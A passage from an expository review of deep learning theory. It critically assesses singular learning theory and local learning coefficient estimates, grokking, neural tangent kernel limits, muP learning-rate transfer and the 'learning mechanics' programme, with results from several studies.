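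The user has to choose the step size η, the pull strength γ, τ, the batch size, the number of steps, how many early steps to discard and how many separate runs to average. Theory suggests τ = *n*/ln *n* for *n* examples, which makes the estimate correct on average in the limit of infinite data. But *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) acknowledges that the theorem behind this choice assumes a bounded region around *w*\*, whereas the pull used in practice only discourages the weights from leaving.

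The effect of these choices is easiest to see when the loss is quadratic. Let μ*ᵢ* be the curvature in direction *i*, and let *r* = 1/√γ be the distance the weights would typically wander in each direction if only the pull restrained them. The estimate is then

½ Σ τ*r*²μ*ᵢ* / (1 + τ*r*²μ*ᵢ*).

A direction with τ*r*²μ = 100 contributes 0.495, one with τ*r*²μ = 1 contributes 0.25, and one with τ*r*²μ = 0.01 contributes 0.005. The estimate therefore includes about one half for each steep direction and almost nothing for shallow ones, and the settings determine which directions count as steep. The true λ of a quadratic loss is half the number of directions with any curvature. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, point out that the formula is half the effective number of well-determined parameters, a quantity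 David MacKay defined in 1992.

An experiment in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* shows how this can mislead. It used 500 examples to fit polynomials of degree up to about 1,000, with inputs between −1 and 1 or in a narrower range. A polynomial is a regular model, so λ should be about half its degree. The estimates were lower, and narrower ranges lowered them further. The paper concludes that restricting the inputs creates singularities. But two polynomials that agree on an interval are the same polynomial, so the restriction makes no coefficient redundant, at least up to the degree that 500 examples can determine. The estimator is a more likely cause. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, *x*²⁰ never exceeds a millionth, so its coefficient hardly affects the loss and the estimator treats it as if it had no effect.

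### Stages of training and the roles of attention heads

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC through the training of small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for what the model had learned in each. The stages matched the appearance of new linguistic abilities and the formation of circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a computation together. The theory gave reason to think there might be stages, but it did not predict their number or what the model would learn in them, so the match is an interpretation made afterwards.

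George Wang and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, by varying the weights of one head at a time. The resulting LLCs separated heads with different roles. Researchers already knew the mechanisms of these models, so the result is a retrodiction and a useful check on the method.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (January 2026) applied the theory to agents that learn from reward. The theory predicts that an agent will move from simple policies that perform badly to complex ones that perform well, so the LLC should rise whenever performance jumps. The paper reports this pattern in a simple grid world. The result tested the theory, since the LLC could have fallen instead.

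### Grokking

In grokking, a network suddenly improves on new data long after it has fitted its training data. The usual example is modular addition with a prime divisor *p*. Singular learning theory offers the attractive explanation that the network first memorises the answers, then moves to a solution that fits the training data equally well but has a lower λ. In 2023 Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob found that the LLC of networks that had learned the general rule grew in proportion to *p*, and that the LLC changed during training much as the loss on new data did.

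Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived formulas for networks with one layer of *K* hidden units, each of which squares its weighted sum. For a typical solution that uses every unit,

λ = ½*K*(3*p* − 1).

This is half the number of weights left after subtracting one per unit, because each unit can be rescaled without changing the output. The formula implies that the LLC of a finished network grows linearly with both *p* and *K*, and the measurements matched this. The linear growth with *K* was a prediction, but the 2023 result had already shown linear growth with *p* in a similar network.

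The formulas do not explain grokking, however. For the main experiment, with *p* = 53 and *K* = 1,024, they give a λ between about 2,783 and 27,136 for memorising solutions and 80,896 for the general solution. These values are not comparable, because the memorising formula treats the hidden weights as frozen and counts only the output weights. If they were comparable, the posterior should favour memorising solutions. Cullen and colleagues note that λ would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct units. The network could use no more than 343 of its 1,024 units for the general solution's λ to fall below even the upper memorising value.

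The evidence that λ falls during grokking therefore comes only from measurement. Cullen and colleagues averaged results over 100 training runs, estimating the LLC from training data alone. The LLC rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on new data rose sharply. They also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. The two measures moved closely together until accuracy levelled off at the end of grokking. The LLC then kept falling to a plateau, while the trace began to rise.

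So the LLC estimate does contain information that the trace doesn't, but this needn't have anything to do with singularities. A quadratic loss with two directions, each with τ*r*²μ = 10, has curvatures that add up to 20 in these units, and the formula above gives an estimate of 0.91. If training sharpens one direction to 30 and flattens the other to 0.1, the sum rises to 30.1 but the estimate falls to 0.53. Cullen and colleagues describe the late phase similarly, as a simpler solution whose remaining directions become sharper. Someone with the full list of curvatures could see this pattern without singular learning theory.

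*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tested a bolder prediction, borrowed from the theory of chemical reactions, that the number of steps between memorising and generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked. A line fitted to the logarithm of the delay sloped downwards, which the paper counts as support, but the fit was poor, and the formula as printed implies an upward slope at any positive temperature. On a second task, in which tiny networks squeeze many features into a few dimensions, the slope was upward, but it turned downward under a different rule for detecting transitions, and the paper calls this result inconclusive. The analogy with chemistry is also doubtful, because the speed of a reaction depends on the energy barrier along the way, not on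 the difference between start and finish. The paper leaves measuring such barriers to future work.

### Compressing language models

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) derived a link between λ and compression before testing it. They proved that a sender who first describes a model and then uses it to encode *n* examples can do so with a code only about λ ln *n* longer than the ideal code. This excess is the main penalty in Watanabe's theorem.

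A solution surrounded by many nearly equivalent parameter settings has a low local learning coefficient (LLC), so the sender can describe it with less precision. Models with higher LLCs should therefore be harder to compress.

They tested this on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. To measure compressibility, they compressed each model until its loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with higher LLCs tended to be less compressible. For quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, the relationship was linear over a large part of training.

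Singular learning theory correctly predicted the direction of the relationship, but the theorem doesn't imply that the relationship is linear for quantisation, because it concerns a specially constructed code and unlimited data. The result also has a simpler explanation. Rounding moves every weight by a small, nearly random amount, and the average rise in loss then depends mainly on the total curvature, so an estimator that measured only curvature would also predict how well a model compresses. Urdshals and colleagues present the result partly as a check on the estimator, since nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. The result shows that the estimates reflect a real property of these models, but not that they equal λ.

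### Checking the sampler

Deep linear networks allow a stricter check, because mathematicians can calculate λ for particular solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five sampling methods on such networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Every method seemed to get the average right at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two variants, based on the RMSProp and Adam training methods, adjust the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. They were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked the networks correctly.

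The errors also depended on the kind of solution. Plain SGLD underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at typical ones, while the two adaptive variants overestimated it at typical ones. A difference in estimated λ between two stages of training could therefore partly reflect a change in the sampler's error.

The true local learning coefficient of a language model is unknown, so researchers cannot choose the step size by checking estimates against it. Hitchcock and Hoogland tried the methods on attention heads in a four-layer transformer and warn that plain SGLD can return plausible but inaccurate values there without any obvious sign of trouble. The RMSProp variant fails conspicuously when the step size is too large, which they consider an advantage. They also stress that no theorem explains why any of these methods work. The existing guarantees effectively require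 the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance, but the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N.

Measuring the LLC during training is also difficult because the estimator subtracts the loss at *w*\*, which makes sense only if *w*\* is a minimum. At a checkpoint where the loss still slopes, the sampler can drift towards lower losses and produce a negative estimate. An alternative estimate, the variance of the sampled losses multiplied by τ², doesn't use the loss at *w*\*. For the loss *u*², it also gives 1/2.

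However, Cai (2026) points out in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* that losses calculated on random batches vary even when the weights stay the same. Cai evaluated each set of weights on several batches and subtracted the variance that came from the choice of batch. In networks trained on MNIST, this noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value at epoch 40. The uncorrected measure fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five training runs. The corrected measure reached a low point in the middle of training and then rose, a change of direction that the noise had hidden. The correction doesn't make the sampler more accurate, and a checkpoint where the loss has a steady slope but no curvature still gives a positive value. Cai therefore does not treat the result as an estimate of λ at such checkpoints.

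### Cheaper spectral measures

Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Dead-Direction Signatures*, used 4,400 forward and backward passes for each LLC estimate, and compared the estimates with measures calculated directly from a layer's activity or gradients. One is the smallest singular value of the activity, which is close to zero when some direction in the layer carries almost no signal. Another measures how strongly the gradients vary along such a "dead" direction. For one checkpoint, the LLC took between 130 and 300 times as much computation as these measures.

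In 30 networks that grokked sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on a few bits hidden among many, the activity measure fell by about seven orders of magnitude and the gradient measure by about fourteen from before grokking until well after it. The LLC stayed on a plateau over the same period. In transformers of four widths that had grokked modular addition, the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of gradients distinguished the widths, ranging over about 18 orders of magnitude, but the LLC estimates showed no clear trend with width. Nine times as much sampling at one width barely reduced the differences between training runs, so a shortage of samples doesn't explain the result.

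In these experiments, the measures that take less compute were clearly better at detecting a change during training, but they don't measure the same thing as λ. For the loss *u*⁴, the curvature at *u* is 12*u*², so moving from *u* = 0.1 to *u* = 0.0001 lowers it a millionfold, while λ at the minimum is 1/4 throughout. The spectral measures show how close the weights have come to a singular solution, whereas λ describes the solution itself. An unchanged LLC estimate could therefore be correct, or the sampler could have missed a change, and we can't tell which because the true values are unknown.

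Shirodkar and Narayanan also show that a common test of LLC estimators is easy to pass. In 14 small linear models with known λ, their LLC estimates had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the true values, but multiplying the width of the hidden layer by the rank of the target matrix gave 0.99. Ranking models of different sizes correctly is therefore weak evidence that an estimator measures λ.

### A known circuit in Pythia-1B

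Researchers can tell little about what a component does from a high or low LLC unless they have identified its role in some other way. Ji and colleagues compared LLCs with independently identified roles in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters and 154 saved checkpoints. Each of its 16 layers has eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position separately, for a total of 144 components.

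The task was to close nested brackets. After "( [", for example, the correct closing bracket is "]". At the last checkpoint, the model's top guess was correct 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues identified the circuit by ablation, which means switching off components and measuring the effect on the model's predictions, and used no information about the loss landscape. They found 26 components that work in five stages, from recognising the brackets to producing the answer. To test this account, they removed the directions that encode which brackets are open from the components that write them. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

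To measure the geometry, they changed the weights of one component at a time and computed the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. This divergence is zero at the trained weights and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum, which removes the baseline problem. They also required the changed model to behave almost like the original: the divergence could be at most 0.02 nats, and accuracy could change by at most two percentage points.

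Ordinary SGLD did not meet this requirement. Ji and colleagues ran it on five components and on the full model at four checkpoints. The table shows how far the weights moved relative to their typical size and how many runs ended with the predictions preserved. It also shows the full model's average loss on closing brackets at the last checkpoint, which was 1.38 nats before sampling.

| Sampler setting | Movement of weights | Runs with predictions preserved | Loss of full model |
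|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, smaller step | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, larger step | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Very low τ | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Very strong pull | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

With the standard settings and the smaller step, the sampler in effect trained the model on the test strings, so the loss fell and nearly all the LLC estimates were negative. With very low τ, the noise destroyed the model, bringing its loss close to the 10.83 nats of guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens. Only an extremely strong pull kept the predictions intact, but the loss then had almost no influence on where the sampler went. Ji and colleagues concluded that tuning could not solve the problem, and excluded draws that changed the predictions too much.

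This casts doubt on LLC values others have obtained by SGLD for models of this size, including other Pythia models. Some of those values may still be right, because settings differ and the RMSProp variant might behave better. But a study should report how far its samples moved and whether the model still worked at those points.

### What remains after curvature

With the draws restricted in this way, Ji and colleagues could separate the LLC estimate into ordinary curvature and everything else. If every weight in a component moves by a random amount of typical size *r*, the average rise in the loss is

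*r*²A + *r*⁴B + smaller terms.

Here A is half the Fisher trace, which is the sum of the curvatures, and B collects the effects that curvature misses. Curvature alone gave the right average to within 0.04% when weights moved by about 2.5% of their typical size, and to within 0.65% when they moved by 10%.

At higher τ, where the estimate counts directions instead of adding up their curvatures, the correction was typically 0.03% of the total. The count did not level off either, as it would at a true λ. In the upper part of the range, it grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in τ*r*². At these settings, the estimate therefore depends mainly on the chosen cut-off between steep and shallow directions.

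Curvature did have some connection with what the components do. Ji and colleagues reasoned that a component should have both high curvature and a large ablation effect when later layers respond strongly to its output. They fixed the method before making the comparison over training, and excluded from the statistics the six checkpoints they had used for tuning. The table gives the median rank correlations between changes in three measures and changes in ablation effects from one checkpoint to the next, adjusted for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

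| Measure | Component's own effect | Typical effect across the model | Own effect, circuit components only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Count of directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The 0.51 for the Fisher trace confirms the prediction, but most of it reflects a model-wide trend. A component's trace tracked the typical ablation effect across the model almost as well as it tracked the effect of ablating that component. The count of directions was more specific to each component, but it hardly tracked the effects of ablating the 26 circuit components, whose roles were known. Ji and colleagues suggest that these components gained influence by strengthening directions that already mattered, which increases the trace but not the count.

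Sensitivity to scaling a component's output gave by far the best result. This is less impressive than it looks, because ablation is itself a scaling of the output to zero. Still, this sensitivity can be used to follow a component through training with little compute and without sampling or λ.

At the last checkpoint, the LLC estimate ranked all 144 components in roughly the same order as ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. Its correlation with the Fisher trace was 0.997, so the LLC added practically nothing to the ranking the Fisher trace gave. On brackets in natural text, the LLC's correlation with ablation fell to 0.16. That figure is uncertain because the test used only 177 closing brackets, and Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on such text.

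The choice of units mattered almost as much. Ji and colleagues had moved each weight in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When they instead moved all weights by the same absolute amount, the correlations were 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The true λ doesn't depend on such choices, which its supporters often cite as an advantage over curvature, but these estimates did.

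Measuring components one at a time can also miss shared roles. The eight heads in the first layer can compensate for one another, so removing all of them does much more damage than the separate removals suggest. The sum of their traces correlated with the sum of their separate effects (0.71), but not with the effect of removing them together (0.03). For pairs of components, a measure of how each changes the model's response to the other predicted some of the joint effect beyond what curvature explained. The correlation was 0.14 to 0.16 on three new sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The effect is small, but it is the study's best evidence that geometry beyond curvature reflects how components work together.

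Ji and colleagues also ran SGLD with the very low τ on every component at every checkpoint. The sampler had moved the weights far outside the region where predictions are preserved, but over the course of training the estimates still correlated at 0.46 with how well the model represented the distance to the most recent open bracket. None of the measures restricted to preserved predictions tracked this. However, the correlation between changes at neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.02, so the estimates and the quality of the representation may just have risen slowly over the same period.

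### Evidence for a statistic and evidence for the theory

Most of these results need only one idea from singular learning theory, which is that a network has many directions in which its weights can change almost freely, and the number of these directions changes during training. Ji and colleagues prove that λ is exactly half the number of independent constraints on a component's weights when small changes to those weights leave that number the same. Curvature is then enough to find λ, and the algebraic geometry adds nothing. Counting directions still gives information that the sum of curvatures misses, as it did after grokking. This has been the LLC's main advantage in practice, but a full list of curvatures gives the same information.

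The theory contributes most distinctively where curvature is zero but the loss still rises, as for *u*⁴. Deep linear networks contain degenerate solutions that ordinary curvature formulas handle wrongly, and the sampler can recover λ there. This is good evidence for the estimator, but not for the claim that such solutions explain how language models learn. Ji and colleagues found almost no sign of them within the region where Pythia-1B's predictions stayed the same.

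Modular addition would allow a more direct test of the theory. Researchers could estimate λ for a memorising solution and a general one, measure the loss of each, and calculate the number of training examples at which the posterior should switch between them. They could then train new networks on datasets of different sizes to see whether the switch happens at that number, and whether the same calculation using curvature alone gives the wrong number.

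## Infinitely wide networks: a theory with a known range

The theory of infinitely wide networks keeps the dataset fixed and lets the number of units in each hidden layer grow without limit, whereas singular learning theory keeps the network fixed and lets the number of examples grow. Its central result reduces the training of a deep network to a problem that statisticians already know how to solve. But the proofs give conditions under which a finite network should behave like an infinitely wide one, and most networks in practical use don't meet them.

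### How training becomes kernel regression

Let *f*(*x*) be a network's output for an input *x*, and suppose gradient descent with very small steps reduces its squared error on examples *xⱼ* with targets *yⱼ*. A weight change that corrects the output for one example also shifts the output for every other input. The size of this side effect depends on

Θ(*x*, *xⱼ*) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*xⱼ*),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Θ is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave this quantity its name, usually shortened to NTK. (A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are.) Adding up the effects of all the examples gives the rate at which the outputs change:

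d*f*(*x*)/d*t* = −η Σ*ⱼ* Θ(*x*, *xⱼ*) [*f*(*xⱼ*) − *yⱼ*],

where η is the learning rate. The equation holds at any width, but it is normally too hard to solve because Θ changes along with the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers widen, Θ approaches a fixed function that doesn't depend on the random starting weights, and that it stays constant during training.

A small linear network with *n* hidden units shows why. Its output is

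*f*(*x*) = (1/√*n*) Σ *aᵢbᵢx*.

The weights start as draws from a standard normal distribution, and the factor 1/√*n* stops the output from growing with width. Suppose the output starts at 0 and the only training example is *x* = 1 with target 1. The output has to change by 1 at any width, but a wider network can spread that change over more weights. The table gives the typical change in the weights, relative to their starting size, and the change in Θ by the time the network fits the example. The last two columns use a factor of 1/*n* instead.

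| Width *n* | 1/√*n*: weights | 1/√*n*: kernel | 1/*n*: weights | 1/*n*: kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.5% | 47% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.005% | 47% | 41% |

With the usual factor, the weights of a very wide network barely move, so the output is almost exactly a linear function of the changes in the weights. (In a network with nonlinear units, it is still a nonlinear function of the input.) If the output starts at zero, training ends at

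*f*(*x*) = Σ*ⱼₖ* Θ(*x*, *xⱼ*) (Θ⁻¹)*ⱼₖ* *yₖ*,

where Θ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix of kernel values between training examples. This is kernel regression, a standard method that predicts the label of a new input from the labels of similar training inputs.

Jacot and colleagues assumed a smooth activation function, a finite training time and layers that become infinitely wide one after another. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) let all the layers widen together and proved that, if the learning rate is below a threshold, the gap between the network and its linear version is at most of order 1/√*n* throughout training. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proved a version for finite ReLU networks, in which the required width grows with the number of training examples.

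The theory makes two main predictions about very wide networks. One is that training should bring the error on the training data to zero, however complicated the loss landscape, unless some examples are redundant under Θ. The error splits into independent components, each of which shrinks as e^(−ηλ*t*) with its own rate λ. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest rates were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the network should learn the first component about 42 times as fast as the second. The slow components tend to be noisier, which is a reason to stop training early.

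The other prediction is that the network does no feature learning, meaning that it doesn't adapt its internal representations to the data. Training hardly changes the activity of each hidden unit, so the network only reweights the random features it started with.

### Where the limit describes real networks

Wide networks trained on small datasets behaved as the theory predicted. Jacot and colleagues trained networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units per layer to change their outputs along a single component, and the wider networks stayed closer to the predicted straight path. Lee and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units on 256 CIFAR-10 images. Its outputs, loss and even individual weights closely followed those of the linear model.

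They also tested a more practical design, a wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and again reported strong agreement. They suggested that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might work this way. But *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) notes that this network seems to have reached slightly less than 80% accuracy on its training data, and that a gap in test accuracy was opening towards the end of training. Lee and colleagues themselves found that the linear approximation's error grew with the size of the dataset.

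The theory also lets researchers calculate how an infinitely wide network would perform. Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to do this for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. They compared the resulting kernels with finite networks of 1,024 channels, without data augmentation or other aids. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with and without a pooling step that averages each channel over the whole image.

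| Layers | Network | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The kernels performed better than finite-width networks at the shallowest depths but worse at the deepest. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits, and that theories of the infinite limit can't yet fully explain why neural networks succeed.

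### Where practical networks depart from it

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that frozen features come from the scale of a model's output rather than from width itself. Multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes almost any model whose output starts near zero behave like its linear version, because tiny changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data. They called this "lazy training". When they trained two standard image networks this way, widened seven- or eightfold, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet.

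These drops exaggerate the value of feature learning. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their own training images, because some components of the error shrank too slowly. Two older methods that don't learn features had scored 82.3% and 84.2%. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reports that a related fixed kernel with local averaging and mirrored images reached 89%, matching AlexNet.

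Measuring the kernel during ordinary training gives more direct evidence. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at various points switched to training its linear version. The kernel changed rapidly at first, and within three or four epochs it outperformed the initial kernel by a factor of three. A linear model that started 15% to 45% of the way through training matched the fully trained network. If the features had been frozen, as the theory predicts, the time of the switch would have made no difference, so the kernel must have absorbed information about the data.

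A comparison at a single dataset size can still mislead, because the better method may change as the data grow. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how quickly the error falls with more data when telling dogs from horses in computer-generated images similar to those in CIFAR-10. The error fell roughly as *n*^(−β), where *n* is now the number of examples.

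| Model | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Starting kernel of the finite network | 0.185 | 42 times |

The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed the learning rate within a practical range, removed the noise of SGD, or trained without early stopping. They tested particular image tasks and do not claim that every dataset and architecture behaves this way.

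They also drew a risky prediction from the theorem. A sufficiently wide network must perform like its kernel, so if an ordinary network does better, widening it must eventually make it worse. With 4,000 training examples, the error first fell as they widened the network, then rose towards the kernel's error. The rise was clearer on a second task, recognising whether a digit is odd or even, where they used 1,000 examples and up to 4,096 channels. The theorem was therefore right about extreme widths. It failed to describe ordinary networks because the equivalence needs a width much greater than the number of training examples, and almost all networks in practice are much narrower than that.

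Some practical training may still fall within this range. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a narrower task, is close to linear in the weights. They also mention NTK-based methods for tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples.

### A second limit and learning-rate transfer

After this failure, theorists looked for a better limit. In the linear network above, replacing 1/√*n* with 1/*n* makes the weights move much further to produce the same output. They then change by 47% at every width, if the learning rate grows in proportion to *n*. An infinitely wide network can therefore learn features if its output starts small enough. In 2018, several groups proved results of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on a task where the correct answer depended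 on three hidden features in 100-dimensional data. Wide networks generalised poorly with 1/√*n*, but their test error stayed close to zero with 1/*n*.

The scaling also affects which learning rate works best. In the standard setup, there is no factor in front of the sum, and the output weights start at about 1/√*n* instead. For the same single example, the kernel is about *n* + 1, and each training step multiplies the error by about 1 − η(*n* + 1). At width 100, a learning rate of 0.0099 removes almost all the error in one step. At width 10,000, the same learning rate multiplies the error by about −98, and training diverges.

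Greg Yang and Edward Hu studied such choices systematically in 2021, in a series of papers called Tensor Programs. They wrote each setting, such as the learning rate, as a constant times a power of the width, and asked which powers give sensible training as the width goes to infinity. According to Simon and colleagues, if training neither diverges nor leaves the network unchanged, the features either freeze, as in the NTK limit, or change. The scaling that makes them change is the *maximal update parametrisation*, or muP.

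If muP keeps the changes in every layer at a similar size as the network widens, the best constants should also approach fixed values. An engineer could then find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one. In 2022 Yang and colleagues tested this by training transformers of different widths on WikiText-2, a collection of text from Wikipedia. The best learning rate fell as the models widened with the standard setup, but stayed nearly the same with muP.

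This is the most useful result in the area, but the theory of infinite width only partly explains it. Like Watanabe's theorem, the theory describes a limit but need not show how quickly a network approaches it, so it doesn't guarantee that networks of practical width are close. Suppose the best learning rate were 0.01 × (1 + 1,000/width). It would approach 0.01, as the theory requires, but at width 256 it would still be 0.049. An engineer who used that value on a much wider model would set the rate almost five times too high.

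Simon and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 that try to close this gap. The studies provide evidence that, under muP, a few statistics of the network's matrices converge at modest widths and approximately determine the best settings. If so, transfer works because these statistics converge quickly, even though the network as a whole may still be far from its limit. A full explanation would have to derive how quickly they converge.

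Researchers have also extended the approach to depth, which again has more than one limit. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to a running total, so the contributions have to shrink as layers are added. In transformers, dividing them by the depth leads to a qualitatively different solution from dividing them by the square root of the depth, and Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which limit matters more.

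### Learning mechanics

Their paper, from April 2026, presents this work as part of a broader science that they call *learning mechanics*. It would describe how networks change during training through average quantities, much as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule. They give five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

1. Some simplified networks, such as deep linear ones, have exact solutions.
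2. Limits such as infinite width reveal behaviour that also appears in finite networks.
3. Simple laws describe some large-scale measurements.
4. Theorists can separate the effects of settings such as width and learning rate.
5. Different networks and datasets share some regularities, including similar internal representations.

One of the laws concerns the steepest curvature of the loss. When training uses the whole dataset at each step, this curvature usually rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there. If the loss has curvature *c* in some direction, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η*c*, so once *c* exceeds 2/η, the weights overshoot by more with each step. Further work showed that training then continues instead of diverging because the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. Later calculations based on this idea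 closely match how the weights of real networks move. Nobody has yet explained quantitatively why the curvature of realistic networks rises in the first place.

Simon and colleagues also set seven requirements for the theory. It should be fundamental, in that it starts from the actual rules of training, and it should be mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive and useful. The last requirement is humility, which means including where the theory breaks down as part of it. They expect theirs to fail for many small or hand-built networks, and accept this to keep the account of large ones simple.

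Simon and colleagues are also open about an assumption behind much of the work, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that a finite network roughly approximates an infinite one, as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. If so, finite size should save computation but generally worsen performance. They say that a general benefit of finite size would refute the hypothesis if nobody could obtain it in any other way. The networks that Vyas and colleagues widened got worse as they approached the lazy limit. A defender of the hypothesis can answer this possible counterexample by arguing that the other limit keeps the benefit of feature learning at infinite width.

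### Objections to the programme

*Quick Paper Review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the paper as an overview but disputes its title. The reviewer says that research in learning mechanics has mostly led to more research that explains known results after the fact. Engineers told the reviewer that these academic theories had not helped them with large language models. The reviewer considers scaling rules such as muP the notable exception, but adds that one can also find them by experiment or derive them from toy models.

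The charge of retrodiction is fair for the curvature law, which researchers measured before they could explain it. It is less fair for the theory of width, which Vyas and colleagues used to predict that very wide networks would get worse, and only later observed this. The classification of scalings also came before the transfer experiments. The point about toy models is largely right, since the two scalings behave differently even in the linear network above. But the classification also rules out a third kind of limit, which a toy model can't do.

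The reviewer also objects to the scope of learning mechanics. It isn't meant to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so it couldn't serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one, and the reviewer thinks it would fall short of a theory of deep learning even if it succeeded. Simon and colleagues largely accept this limit. They compare their programme to physics and leave the mechanisms inside trained networks to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. They hope their theory can give that field's assumptions firmer support, for example by deriving when a network represents a concept as a direction in its activity.

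A commenter defended the theory on different grounds, arguing that if the best language models are so hard to explain with sophisticated mathematics of learning, the missing complexity is probably in the data. The commenter added that researchers could not have drawn this conclusion from a weaker theory. The reviewer replied that the random-label experiments of 2016 had already shown that a theory of generalisation must refer to what the network is trained to learn. The reviewer also doubted that a theory of data would be any more useful in practice, and pointed out that generalisation depends on the learner's inductive bias as well as on the data.

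The kernel experiments support the reviewer on this last point, because the network and its kernels had the same data and architecture and differed only in how they learned.

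## Signs of overreach, tried on new theories

The four frameworks have had similar histories, and in each the trouble came mostly from the bridging assumptions.

| | Information bottleneck | Free energy principle | Singular learning theory | Infinitely wide networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved result | The form of the best summary of a signal whose statistics are known | Under strict conditions, a system with a steady state and a Markov blanket changes, on average, as if performing inference | How Bayesian free energy grows as data increase without limit | Training a wide enough network amounts to kernel regression |
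| Weakest bridging assumption | Binned activity shows how much information a layer keeps | Brains meet those conditions | SGD settles where the posterior concentrates | Practical networks are wide enough for their features to stay fixed |
| Prediction that held | Two OLMo2 language models first fitted, then compressed | Connections in neuron cultures changed as a fitted model forecast | Language models with a higher LLC were harder to compress | Very wide networks got worse, approaching their kernel's error |
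| Prediction that failed | Every deep network trained by SGD compresses | The flow across a chemical spot's edge forms a blanket | A singularity sets how fast free energy grows in modular addition | Realistic image networks train almost linearly |
| Proponents' response | Disputed the measurements; some later redefined information | Called the principle a mathematical tool and limited the claim to averages | Separated the question the theory answers from the one it leaves open | Stated where the limit applies and derived another with feature learning |

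Neither prediction in the free energy column follows from the principle alone, because each needed added assumptions.

The frameworks differ most in how their proponents responded to problems. Infinite-width theorists developed a second limit, which led to learning-rate transfer, the kind of new fact Lakatos asked for. The generalised bottleneck redefines information, but so far this has mostly restored the theory's original plots.

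### Six warning signs

These cases share six signs of overreach:

1. The result depends on how researchers measured it, as the compression of 2017 depended on the bins.
2. Readers take a technical word in its everyday sense, as when "inference" in the free energy principle suggests a mechanism that infers something.
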